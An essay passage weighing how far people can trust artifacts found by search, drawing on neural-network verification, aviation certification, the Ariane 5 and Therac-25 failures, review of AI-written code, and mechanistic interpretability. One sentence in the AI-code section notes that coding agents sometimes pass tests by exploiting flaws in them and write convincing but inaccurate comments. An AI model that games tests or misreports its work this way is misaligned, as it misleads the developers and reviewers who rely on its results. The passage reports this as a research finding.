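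The table takes up more than two gigabytes, even after the designers thinned it out by a factor of about 180. The latest versions of one widely used flight computer have about half a gigabyte of memory. Researchers therefore trained networks to reproduce the scores. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a set of 45 networks that together need less than three megabytes. Each takes the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and gives a score for each of five options: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn left or right. The system chooses the option with the lowest score.

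Earlier versions of the system had gone through 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient for networks, because a network also accepts every value between the ones tested. They wanted to prove statements about whole ranges of inputs.

Each network has 300 neurons. A neuron outputs its total if that is positive ("on") and zero otherwise ("off"). For any given pattern of on and off neurons, the network reduces to linear formulas, and standard methods can determine what values these can take. But there are 2<sup>300</sup> patterns, or about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>, which is too many to check one at a time.

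The team's program, Reluplex, looks for an input that breaks a given rule. It starts with values that may contradict one another and repairs them step by step. For example, it can check whether the output of a tiny network can be 0.5 or more. The network has one input between 0 and 1 and two neurons. The first neuron receives the input, the second receives its negative, and the output is their sum. Reluplex starts with every value at 0 and raises the output to 0.5. The first neuron must then put out 0.5, so its total and the input must also be 0.5. The second neuron now has a total of −0.5 and puts out 0. All the values agree, so the output can be 0.5, and Reluplex has found this without checking the on and off cases separately.

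When repairs to a neuron keep failing, Reluplex splits the problem into two cases, one with that neuron on and one with it off. Each choice narrows the possible values of other neurons, and the team often found that splitting about a tenth of the neurons settled the rest. If every case ends in a contradiction, no input in the range breaks the rule.

Katz and colleagues tested ten rules, each on the networks it applied to.

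| Rule | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | Held for 41, no answer in time for 4 |
| In similar situations, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | Held for 1, broken by 35 |
| If the other aircraft is straight ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two rules) | 42 each | Held for all |
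| The advice is consistent within a particular region (four rules) | 1 each | Held for all |
| With a large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer in time |
| With a large vertical separation and "weak left" as the previous advice, the advice is "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Broken |

In the last case, Reluplex found an input for which the network's output differed from the table's. Simulations had already shown signs of the problem, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The old proofs would not apply to the retrained network.

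The 35 networks that broke the second rule were acceptable, and the rule itself was at fault. The networks were strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, which could make "clear of conflict" the worst option even when the other aircraft was far away. Recognising that the rule was wrong took knowledge of collision avoidance that no solver could supply.

The proofs also have limits. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed, and although the team checked that rounding errors stayed small, this did not strictly guarantee the results. The team also showed that the general problem is NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in the class NP. Anyone can confirm a violation by running the network once, but finding one, or ruling it out, can take a very long time. The first rule alone took about four and a half days of computing. Ten rules also leave most of the advice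 unchecked, since a network could obey all ten and still advise a wrong turn in a situation that none of them covers.

### Overriding the network where it is wrong

A *safety net* deals with those other situations. Developers run the network on every entry in the table and store the table's correct advice in a list of exceptions wherever the two disagree. In flight, the system uses the stored advice if the current situation is on the list, and the network's advice otherwise.

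Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (*On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, 2026) built such systems for simplified, openly available versions of the collision-avoidance tables, one for turning and one for climbing or descending.

| | Turning | Climbing or descending |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Table entries per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Entries the networks got right, on average | 99.65% | 97.77% |
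| Total size (1 MiB is about a million bytes) | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

By these figures, the lists of exceptions contain roughly 7,500 entries for turning and 800,000 for climbing or descending. With these lists, each system gives the table's advice at every entry, and a less accurate network would only need a longer list. The team could train and test on the same data, normally a serious mistake, because the network only had to memorise a known table. EASA asks developers to limit how much worse a network may do on new inputs than in training, but the limits statistical theory gives for large networks are usually too loose to be useful. Here the difference in performance is zero because there are no new inputs.

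The network never receives inputs between the table's entries, because the system rounds every situation to the nearest entry before consulting it. Real aircraft do fly between entries, and the original system handled this by blending the scores of neighbouring entries. Comparing the network with the table doesn't show whether rounding is good enough. An earlier safety net, described by Christensen and colleagues in 2021, avoided this problem. Its developers divided the inputs into 304,000 boxes and used proof tools to check that the network agreed with the table throughout each box. They added any box where the tools couldn't confirm this to the list of exceptions. But that study covered only one fixed speed for each aircraft and one value of the remaining time.

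Christensen and colleagues compare their systems with a table of at least four gigabytes, but that table covers a much larger problem, so the comparison exaggerates the memory saved. For the problem their systems handle, a plain list of the best advice at each entry, at one byte per entry, would take about 2 megabytes for turning and 36 for climbing or descending. Both lists are smaller than the safety nets. The team estimates that better storage could shrink the larger safety net to about 20 MiB, but the plain list could be packed more tightly too. The demonstration therefore supports the guarantee more than it supports using a network at all. A network might well save memory on the full problem, where each part of the turning table would have about 1.2 billion entries instead of 53,792, but nobody has built a safety net of that size.

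The guarantee is still relevant to Flint's argument. Nobody has to know how the network arrives at its advice, because the table specifies the right answer for every case the system can encounter, and a computer can check the network's answer against the table in each one. But the table's designers had to understand the problem well enough to model how aircraft move and decide how to weigh a needless turn against a collision. If they got that wrong, the safety net will reproduce the mistake.

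### A network that suggests a cruising altitude

The clearest example of a regulator accepting evidence about an airborne network involves a function that Collins Aerospace, an aircraft electronics maker, developed to recommend a cruising altitude to the pilot. A conventional algorithm can work out the best altitude but needs a lot of computing, so the company trained a small network to replace it.

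Collins and the FAA deliberately chose a function that could do little harm, because it only makes suggestions and the pilot decides. It is therefore at level D, where a failure would mean slightly more work for the crew. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, describe the evidence that the company submitted. It covered the network's design, the conditions in which it should work, the source of the training data, how the training was done, and test results for accuracy and reliability. The FAA then approved a document setting out how evidence of this kind can satisfy its regulations. This approval covers a method, which a company can use when it seeks approval for a product.

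The low level matters because even conventional software can remain close to a black box at level D. Testing alone could support the permitted rate of one failure in 1,000 hours, given about 3,000 hours without a failure. The case shows that the FAA will accept a network where it demands little understanding of ordinary code, but not whether it would accept one at level A.

Collins has also worked on stronger evidence. *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* (Clavière, 2025) presents a method the company used to verify a network for an avionics function. The method divides the possible inputs into cells and tries to prove that the network's error stays below a limit throughout each cell. Where the proof fails, engineers obtain more data and divide the cell further.

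The proofs use *abstract interpretation*, which in its simplest form feeds ranges through the network instead of single numbers. If a neuron calculates 2*x* − *y*, where *x* lies between 1 and 2 and *y* between 0 and 1, its output lies between 1 and 4. Repeating this for each layer gives a range that must contain the final output, but that range may be much too wide. Suppose two neurons always have the same value, somewhere between 1 and 4. Their difference is always 0, but the ranges alone show only that it lies between −3 and 3. The ranges are narrower in smaller cells, so the proof is more likely to succeed.

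Unlike ordinary measurements, this method covers the gaps between test points. But to put a limit on the error throughout a cell, engineers must also know something about how much the right answer can vary there. The measurements of NASA's evolved antenna required the same kind of knowledge. The method suits only networks with a few inputs. Dividing each input into ten ranges makes 1,000 cells for three inputs but 100 billion billion for 20, and a network that processes camera images takes many thousands of pixels as inputs.

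### The rules in late 2026

The joint committee's standard will be called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 at SAE. In August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and hoped to publish in June 2026. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence*, still lists it as a draft, with a target date of December 31, 2026. Further reports, including one on systems that learn by trial and error, are due in mid-2027.

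The first edition will cover only networks that developers train in advance on examples with known answers and that don't change in use. It will also go no higher than level C, which is for failures with "major" effects, because the committee has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B. EASA will also initially reject applications in which a network forms part of a level A or B item, even if the network is only a small part of a larger system.

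Europe is developing legislation separately. EASA published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, on November 10, 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal sets out a general framework for trustworthy AI and covers AI that assists people and AI that works in a team with them. These categories describe how much authority the AI has and are separate from the design assurance level. A second proposal, promised for 2026, is supposed to add the framework to the rules for each area of aviation.

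In September 2026, EASA was still moving toward requirements for particular areas, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). EASA's paper for a conference of aviation authorities that month (EASA, 2026) lists the first proposal and a new draft of the agency's technical guidance, dated June 3, but not the second proposal. Bezzecchi and colleagues had expected EASA's first formal approvals of machine-learning systems by the end of 2025, but the agency's paper doesn't mention any.

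The cap at level C is a sensible precaution, but it works only if the hazard assessment is correct. Boeing mistakenly graded an unwanted activation of MCAS as "major", which is the most serious grade that the new standard will allow for a network. A similar mistake about a network would allow it to be used in a role that the cap is meant to rule out.

### What "explainability" asks for

EASA also requires explainability, but its definition is less demanding than Flint's requirement that people understand how an artifact works. The system must give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" about how it produces its results, at a suitable time and level of detail. EASA's 2026 paper describes this information as what people need to understand a system's purpose, limits, assumptions and outputs.

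What counts as suitable depends on who is asking. A pilot who receives a suggested altitude may need to know which winds it assumes and when not to rely on it, but doesn't need to know the network's weights. Engineers and certifiers need enough information to find faults and justify the network's behaviour. They might use a heatmap, which marks the parts of an image that most affected the output. A heatmap can reveal that a runway detector is responding to a shadow, but it doesn't explain what the network will do with the next image. Engineers might also extract a set of simple rules that roughly match the network. In Flint's terms, those rules are a story, and someone would have to check that it is accurate.

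Approval doesn't require full insight into the network. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that where developers can't achieve it, EASA expects additional safety measures to reduce the remaining risk. The UK CAA's *trustworthiness of machine learning based systems*, a consultation document that sets out EASA's framework, also refers to mitigating the residual risk of the "AI black box". The FAA wants people to be able to understand or oversee a system's decisions, and a pilot can reject a suggested altitude without knowing how the network chose it.

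Regulators are therefore prepared to accept networks whose inner workings nobody can explain, but only where a failure would do limited harm. This fits the weaker form of Flint's conclusion, that it is very difficult to establish trust in such an artifact, but doesn't establish the stronger form. EASA excludes levels A and B because there is little operational experience and no accepted way to provide the assurance, and it intends to review the limit as methods improve. Collision avoidance is the most promising candidate because engineers can check the network against a table. No such table exists for a network that finds runways in camera images, since nobody can list every possible image with the right answer.

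## Do people understand the code they reuse?

Flint's other example of trust in practice is copying code from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. In *Search versus design* he writes that he may copy code into his own program, "but not before understanding how it works". A careful programmer may well do this, but many others copy code without understanding it, and nobody could understand all the code in a modern program.

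### Copied snippets

For *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (2017), Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues collected 3,834 distinct pieces of security-related Android code from Stack Overflow, such as code for encrypting data. They labelled some by hand, trained a classifier to label the rest, and judged about 30% of them insecure. They then found code from this collection in 15.4% of 1,305,820 free apps from Google's app store. Of the apps with such code, 97.9%, or 196,403 apps, contained at least one insecure snippet.

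One snippet appeared in 180,388 apps. When an app opens an encrypted connection, the server presents a certificate to prove its identity, which the app should check. The snippet replaces this check with an empty procedure, so the app accepts any certificate, and an attacker who controls the network can pose as the user's bank. Only 441 apps contained a secure snippet for this kind of connection.

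An app with the empty procedure still loads every page, so it passes ordinary tests. But anyone who knew what the procedure was for would notice that it was empty.

The study has limits as evidence about understanding. Fischer and colleagues examined code, not the people who used it, and some developers may have turned off the check on purpose while testing and forgotten to turn it back on. Most of the insecure matches were to code in questions, not answers, so the person asking and the app's developer may both have copied it from somewhere else. Without the most common snippet, the share of apps with an insecure copy falls from 15% to 3.4%.

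Other users' opinions gave little protection. Insecure answers with a warning averaged 15.5 votes, compared with 6.2 for those without one, and snippets with higher scores tended to appear in more apps. Voters were probably rewarding code that did what they wanted. Flint's rule is therefore good advice that programmers often don't follow.

### Trusting a package

Programmers also reuse whole packages of code, which they install without copying or reading the text. Black Duck, a company that audits software, reported in 2025 that the commercial programs it examined contained an average of 911 open-source components. Nearly two-thirds of these were included because another component needed them. At one working day per component, one person would need more than three and a half years to read them all, and most would have changed by then.

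Flint doesn't read all the packages he uses either. He relies on a simple account of what Postgres does, for example. So he must hold that users need to know the interface, while other people check that the account of it is accurate.

Someone who reuses a popular package depends heavily on its other users and its maintainers. Many users try the package in different conditions and report what goes wrong. Its source code is public, so a suspicious user can inspect it. The maintainers can fix a fault and send the fix to everyone.

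In March 2024, Andres Freund, a software engineer, noticed that remote logins to Linux computers were taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to xz, a package for compressing files, and found that someone had hidden a back door in it. Linux distributors then withdrew the affected versions. Freund could use xz without understanding it, but he needed to be able to investigate it when something looked wrong.

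A pasted snippet has less of this protection, because a correction to the original post doesn't reach the copies. Faults can also go unnoticed in public source code, as an error in Timsort did for years.

Knowing the interface can also be hard work, and a supplier that understands its own system thoroughly can still be wrong about what another system will send it. Pehrson's *Software Development for the Boeing 777* describes an aircraft with more than 4 million lines of software, 2.5 million of them new, in 79 systems from suppliers around the world. Boeing put the definitions of more than 40,000 digital data items into a database and used a tool to compare each supplier's definition of an item with the definition used by the systems that received it. The comparison revealed over 50,000 discrepancies in the first two months.

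A newly trained network has an interface but no users yet. Its makers can publish the weights, but a user who suspects a problem can't read them to find its cause the way Freund did, and retraining the network to fix a fault produces a new artifact. Not everything produced by search has these disadvantages. AlphaDev's sorting routines are short enough to read, and they gained users and maintainers when they were added to the C++ library.

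### Ariane 5

Even a long record of success can mislead people who move software to a new setting. On June 4, 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board traced the failure to software that had worked well on Ariane 4 (*Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, 1996).

Ariane 5 carried two inertial reference systems, which measure its orientation and movement. Both ran the same software, which was practically the same as on Ariane 4. Part of it aligned the unit before launch, which normally took at least 45 minutes. On Ariane 4, this part kept running until about 40 seconds after lift-off, so that if a countdown stopped in its last few seconds, the launch team could restart the countdown without waiting for a new alignment. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch procedure and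 didn't need it, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they thought it unwise to change software that worked.

During the flight, the alignment software calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit whole number, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, and about 30 seconds after lift-off the number became too large to convert.

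The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any such error. The backup unit shut down first, and the active unit followed about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that hadn't happened, and the force of the air broke up the rocket. The alignment software would have stopped by itself about ten seconds later.

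Engineers had checked every operation that might cause this kind of error and found seven variables at risk. Protecting a variable takes some of the computer's capacity, and they wanted to use no more than 80% of it, so they protected only four. They left the other three unprotected, including the one for horizontal velocity, because they reasoned that these values were physically limited or had a large safety margin.

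That reasoning was safe for Ariane 4's trajectory. The board found no evidence that anyone had checked the reasoning against trajectory data, and the project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification. The source code contained no direct explanation of why the three variables were unprotected. The board concluded that the amount of documentation had hidden the assumption from outside reviewers, although nobody had meant to hide it.

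Ariane 4's successful flights were therefore evidence that the software worked on Ariane 4's flight path. A thousand more would not have tested the larger values that Ariane 5 produced. Shutting down a faulty unit makes sense if a component has failed at random, but the backup didn't help here because both units had the same design error.

A test would have found the fault even if the testers hadn't known that the unprotected conversion existed. The board concluded that feeding simulated Ariane 5 flight data into a unit on the ground would have exposed the fault, and simulations after the accident reproduced it. Flint could point out that someone who knew about the conversion, and the reason for it, could also have predicted the failure.

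The project originally planned to include the real units in its full flight simulations, but dropped the plan in 1992, partly because engineers considered the units already fully qualified. The board recommended complete simulations with as much real equipment as possible, and a review to identify every implicit assumption in the code and in the documents that justified it.

### Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, some of them fatal. Leveson and Turner (1993) report in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* that its manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, had developed its software from the software of the earlier Therac-6. The software also contained routines from the Therac-20, though the company's quality assurance manager apparently didn't know this. One programmer had written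 the software over several years and left very little documentation.

On the two machines before the Therac-25, the computer only added convenience to hardware that could work without it. The Therac-20 had independent circuits that monitored the beam and mechanical interlocks that prevented unsafe operation. The company relied more on software in the Therac-25 and chose not to duplicate all these protections.

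One of the Therac-25's software errors, which contributed to deaths in Tyler, Texas, arose because several tasks could change the same data without proper coordination. Leveson and Turner explain that the Therac-20 contained the same error, but its interlocks prevented injuries, and nobody recognised the error until after the Therac-25 accidents. The Therac-20's safety record therefore reflected the combination of its software and interlocks. Leveson and Turner conclude that safety is a quality of the system in which people use the software, not of the software itself.

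The company's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors, on the grounds that testing and use had reduced them. It gave the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy as one in 100 billion, without justification. The quality assurance manager later told users that the software had gone through 2,700 hours of testing, but when questioned said this meant 2,700 hours of use. Even 2,700 hours without a failure would have supported only a claim that the software failed no more than about once every 900 hours.

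Engineers still remove hardware backups. In *The Therac-25*, written 30 years after the accidents, Leveson notes that software often controls the backups that remain.

The engineers of Ariane 5 and the Therac-25 reused software whose safety depended on something in its old setting, and nobody had recorded this where they would see it. On Ariane 4, the flight path kept a number small enough for the software to handle. On the Therac-20, hardware interlocks stopped a dangerous beam. People had designed both programs and could read them, so design alone doesn't ensure that anyone records a part's limits.

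When an artifact is produced by search, there may be nobody who could have recorded the assumptions it depends on. Someone on the Ariane project had reasoned about horizontal velocity and could have written that reasoning down in the code. But nobody decided that Thompson's evolved circuit should depend on the temperature and on one particular piece of silicon, and he discovered these limits only by testing it in other conditions.

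### Reusing software in aircraft

Under DO-178C, an aviation software standard, a manufacturer that wants to reuse software has to analyse what has changed, including the program, the aircraft, the computer and the level of assurance required, and redo any checks that the changes affect.

Manufacturers can also ask for credit for a program's service history, but many hours of use aren't enough. They have to show that they tracked changes to the software, that users reported problems reliably, and that the old operating conditions are relevant to the new ones. Ariane 4's record might have met the first two requirements, but it would have failed the third.

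Software often lacks the documents required for approval, especially if the manufacturer bought it off the shelf. Engineers may then reconstruct the missing requirements from the code. Rierson's *Reverse Engineering* gives DO-178C's definition of this practice as developing "higher level software data from existing software data". Regulators accept the resulting account of the software even though engineers write it after the code, rather than alongside it as Flint's designers do.

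*Reverse Engineering for Software and Digital Systems* (Romanski, DeWalt and Daniels, 2016), an FAA-sponsored study, found that 40% of the 162 people who answered its software survey had worked on a project that used reverse engineering. Some 18% of those who approve software said they rejected any such project, but developers reported that fewer than 5% were initially rejected, and almost all eventually won approval. One example was an open-source library of supporting code for the programming language Ada, which lacked the documents that aviation requires. After engineers reconstructed them, the FAA approved the library for use up to level A on the Boeing 787.

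An engineer trying to explain a function that receives a value's memory address might write a requirement that the function check the address before using it. If the code contains no such check, the engineer has found a fault before running any new tests.

This seems to happen often. Romanski and colleagues analysed 13 projects at Verocel, a company that does this work, and counted 2,064 problems that engineers had to fix or justify leaving alone. People found 77% of them by judgment and the other 23% by testing. Engineers found more than half while working out the requirements. The software had already been debugged and informally tested when Verocel received it.

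These figures show that writing an explanation can reveal faults that earlier tests missed, even if the explanation comes after the code. They don't prove that reading is better than testing, because the engineers developed the full set of tests only after writing the requirements, when they had already found many of the faults. Two of the study's three authors also worked for Verocel companies.

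The explanation has to add something that the code doesn't already show. Romanski and colleagues warn against requirements that just restate each line, because tests based on them would be no better than tests written from the code. Even an accurate description may describe a mistake. An engineer can work out from the code how a program calculates a tangent, but not whether the aircraft needs that calculation or how precise it has to be. Romanski and colleagues therefore recommend involving experts who know what the system should do and others who know the code, possibly including the original programmer.

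### Code that an AI wrote

Programmers now have far more unfamiliar code to handle. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) cites Google's report that AI produces 75% of the company's new code. Much of the evidence about how people check such code comes from pull requests, which are proposed changes that others can review before someone merges them into a shared program.

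*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examined public projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged pull requests from AI agents had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen close to the figure for human-written ones, about 14%. But for 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had given the agent the task. The comparable figure for human-written ones was 21.5%. Whether AI code gets more or less independent review than human code depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as the author.

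Another study, *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), is less reassuring. It found that 71% of agent-written pull requests had a recorded review, but other AI tools did all the reviewing in 57.6% of those cases, so people left a recorded review on only about 30% of the total. The two studies differ in the projects they cover and what they count, and people can read code without leaving a comment. But a comment doesn't prove that anyone understood the code either, since about a quarter of the human comments were instructions to an agent.

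Other measures also conflict. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments than those from humans, but Agarwal and colleagues found less discussion of agents' work. These counts don't measure how closely people read the code.

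Xia and Miller followed code in 182 open-source projects for about a year. Later changes replaced or removed AI-written and human-written lines at similar rates overall, but AI-written lines needed corrections 49% more often (95% confidence interval 5% to 112%). After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of AI-written lines and 2.7% of human-written lines. Automatic scanners found 1.5 times as many serious security weaknesses per line in the AI-written code.

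AI-written code tended to need more later changes relative to human code in projects that merged more changes without review, about 6% more for each additional 10 percentage points of unreviewed changes. This doesn't prove that review reduces later changes, because projects that skip reviews may be careless in other ways. Some of the code counted as human probably came from AI tools, which would make the true differences between AI and human code larger than the measured ones.

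Programmers can also finish a task with an AI's help without learning how the result works. In a 2026 trial by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, 52 mostly junior programmers used an unfamiliar Python library. Those who had AI help averaged 50% on a quiz about what they had just done, compared with 67% for those who wrote the code by hand. Participants who asked the AI for explanations as well as code tended to do better. The trial was small, and experienced programmers working on familiar code may lose less understanding.

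AI-written code is produced much like other products of search. Training shaped the model that writes it, and an agent may try one version after another until one passes the tests, sometimes by exploiting a flaw in them. The agent may add a comment explaining each step, but a convincing comment may be inaccurate.

Unlike a network's weights, the code usually has named functions with definite jobs, and it calls packages that people already know. A reader can examine one function at a time, and an aviation engineer can trace a line to a requirement. Flint's counting argument has little force here. Language models learn from code that people wrote for one another to read, so their code tends to have a similar form.

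That makes checking possible, but it doesn't mean anyone has checked. Xia and Miller point out that before AI, developers could produce code only as fast as they could understand and write it. The author of a human-written function has normally thought about how it works, even if no reviewer has. If a developer merges an agent's function without reading it, perhaps nobody has thought about how it works. An engineer who later had to reconstruct the function's requirements would have names and functions to work from, but no original programmer to ask.

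## Can structure be recovered after a search, or required of it?

A trained network consists of weights, with no named functions for an engineer to start from. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to work out from the weights what computation a network performs, which is what Flint said he would want to do with a network that sorts. Other researchers try to make the search produce something readable in the first place, or return evidence that a machine can check.

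### A network that adds by turning circles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a small transformer that adds two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and gives the remainder after division by 113. For 100 and 50, the answer is 150 − 113 = 37. Clocks do the same with 12, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock.

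The team trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon answered all the training pairs correctly but still failed on most of the others. Its accuracy on those rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 rounds of training. By then it could no longer be relying on memorised answers alone, and the team worked out how it was finding the answers.

The network turns addition into rotation, in three steps:

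1. It converts each number into a position on a circle, which it records as a sine and a cosine. The number *a* gets the angle 2π*ka*/113, where *k* is a fixed whole number.
2. It combines the two positions into the position for their sum, using the school formula cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y* and the matching formula for the sine.
3. For each possible answer, it turns back by that answer's angle and takes the cosine of what is left. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only for the right answer, which leaves no angle or a whole number of turns.

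One circle doesn't separate the right answer clearly enough from some wrong ones, so the network uses five, with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On the first circle, an answer that is too high by 8 scores 0.998, because it is off by 8 × 14 = 112 steps and a full turn is 113. On the second circle, the same answer scores −0.99. If all five circles count equally, it scores about 1.4 in total, while the right answer scores 5.

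Nanda and colleagues tested this account by changing the network. Of its 512 main neurons, 433 closely follow a formula based on a single circle, and replacing those neurons' outputs with the formula's values left accuracy unchanged. Performance became much worse when they removed any one of the five circles from the final scores, but improved when they kept only the five circles, so the rest of the scores was mostly noise.

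This is close to the procedure Flint imagined, and it worked on a network that nobody had designed to be readable. The network found the general method only when the team penalised large weights during training or used a similar restraint. The result shows that people can sometimes recover the structure of a trained network, though doing so here took a lot of manual work. Nobody needed to know the structure to verify this network, because anyone could have tried all 12,769 pairs in moments.

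Recovering structure also depends on knowing what to look for. Networks that multiply in the same kind of arithmetic seemed to lack such a simple pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the mathematical tool researchers had used, which suits addition. With a tool suited to multiplication, the pattern is simple again, because the network turns multiplication into addition. With 7 in place of 113, for example, the powers of 3 run 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, 1. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add their places in this list, second and third, and read off the fifth entry, 5, which equals 12 − 7.

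An account can also be plausible but incomplete. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) describes two earlier teams that studied the same kind of network on the same task and proposed different algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that different training settings can lead to different mechanisms for the same addition task, so an account of one network may not fit another.

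### Measuring an explanation by the proof it shortens

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found a way to measure how much an explanation contributes to verification. Running a small network on every input establishes its accuracy, but someone who understands the network should be able to guarantee nearly the same accuracy with far fewer calculations.

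The team trained 151 small transformers to output the largest number in a list of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are about 16.8 million such lists, and the networks were right on 99.92% of them on average. The team examined one network and found that it gives more attention to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so a number five higher than another gets almost 500 times as much. Measurements on the other 150 networks were consistent with the same explanation.

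They then wrote 102 proof strategies that varied in how much of this explanation they used. Each one uses a network's weights to calculate a minimum accuracy over all possible lists.

| Strategy | What it uses | Guaranteed accuracy, on average | Calculations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every list | Nothing about the mechanism | 99.92% | About 140 trillion |
| "Cubic" proof | The network's division into separate paths, and the fact that a number's place in the list hardly matters | 95.3% | About 34 million |
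| "Sub-cubic" proof | Also the fact that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size | 70.2% | About 2 million |

The cubic proof saves work because the network averages the contributions of the numbers it attends to. For example, if the network is right on every list that ends in 30, has 50 as its largest number, and otherwise contains only 10s or only 20s, it must also be right on lists that mix 10s and 20s, such as 10, 50, 20, 30. The proof therefore needs to cover only lists with at most three different numbers. This takes about 4 million times fewer calculations than trying every list, and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points.

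Further simplification helped less. Some strategies guaranteed only about 28%, and without certain mathematical tricks the guarantee could fall almost to zero. For proofs of the same length, guarantees tended to be better when the explanation fit the network more closely.

The main obstacle was small errors that nobody could explain. A network calculates its attention scores by multiplying several tables of weights, and the team could describe each table as a simple pattern plus a small remainder. The remainders hardly affect the result in practice, but a proof has to allow for the worst way they could combine unless somebody can show why they don't. A hundred errors of 0.01 with random signs typically add up to about 0.1, but they could add up to 1, and later layers may magnify the total. In one of the team's attempts, the worst case was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, which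 made the guarantee useless.

Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors stay small. This is a problem for Flint's method of checking. Understanding the main mechanism explains why the network is usually right, but a person checking it still has to rule out interference from everything else. In Flint's terms the remainder is glue, and even a little of it takes a lot of work to check when nobody knows what it does.

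The method can still settle which of several explanations is better. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues examined the two rival explanations of the algorithm that networks use to combine two rearrangements of a set of objects into one. Five objects have 120 rearrangements, which make 14,400 pairs. Neither earlier explanation led to a useful guarantee. A new one, which combined elements of both with structure the earlier teams had missed, led to a guarantee of at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, in about a third of the time needed to try every pair.

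### How far this reaches in larger models

People had to write these proof strategies by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes automating them with a *crosscoder*, a second network trained to describe activity across many of a model's layers as a combination of a few features. In principle, anyone could turn a model's crosscoder into a proof about the model. The experiments used small language models, mainly one with 33 million weights that writes simple stories. The method gave meaningful limits on the error within single layers, but none for a whole model.

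*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) has a narrower aim. Its algorithms look for the part of a network responsible for a behaviour and prove that this part agrees with the whole network throughout a range of inputs. The experiments covered image-recognition networks.

Another response to unexplained noise is to settle for an estimate. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, calculate a network's average output from its weights without running it on any examples. They follow the averages and correlations of the neurons' values from layer to layer and ignore finer detail. For the same amount of computing, this method beat sampling by a factor of more than 100 in some cases, and its advantage grew as the events being estimated became rarer. This is promising because ordinary testing is weakest on rare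 failures. But an estimate comes without a guarantee, and the networks were untrained, with random weights. Training might create the kind of detail that the method ignores.

In language models, a single neuron often responds to many unrelated things, so researchers train a stand-in that reproduces part of the model's calculation with features that are easier to label. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested such stand-ins for five families of models, with at most about 2 billion weights each. They replaced one word in a sentence with a synonym and compared the 20 strongest features before and after. In the worst layer of one stand-in for GPT-2, an early language model, the two sets overlapped by only 27%. The overlap was 5% when another language model reworded the whole sentence. For the other stand-ins, the overlap in the worst layer after a one-word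 change ranged from 37% to 70%.

In one example, the feature labels for a request first described cultivating a pathogen, then described workplace culture after a small change to the request. A safety reviewer who relied on the labels would have blocked the first version and allowed the second. Some of this instability comes from the model itself, since GPT-2's prediction of the next word changed in 21% of the one-word swaps.

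Ladner and Althoff also used formal methods to bound how far a stand-in can differ from the model when someone rewords the input. Special training reduced this bound by about 90% for one stand-in. Even then, they could prove that only two or three of the 20 strongest features would survive rewording. Their tools cannot yet handle a whole language model, so they work on one layer at a time.

The November 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes these difficulties as open challenges, not fundamental barriers. It adds that even a correct account of a mechanism doesn't mean people can reliably control the behaviour. Methods for recovering structure have advanced a long way since Flint wrote in 2020, but so far they support guarantees only for networks small enough that other methods could often have checked them.

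### Models short enough to read

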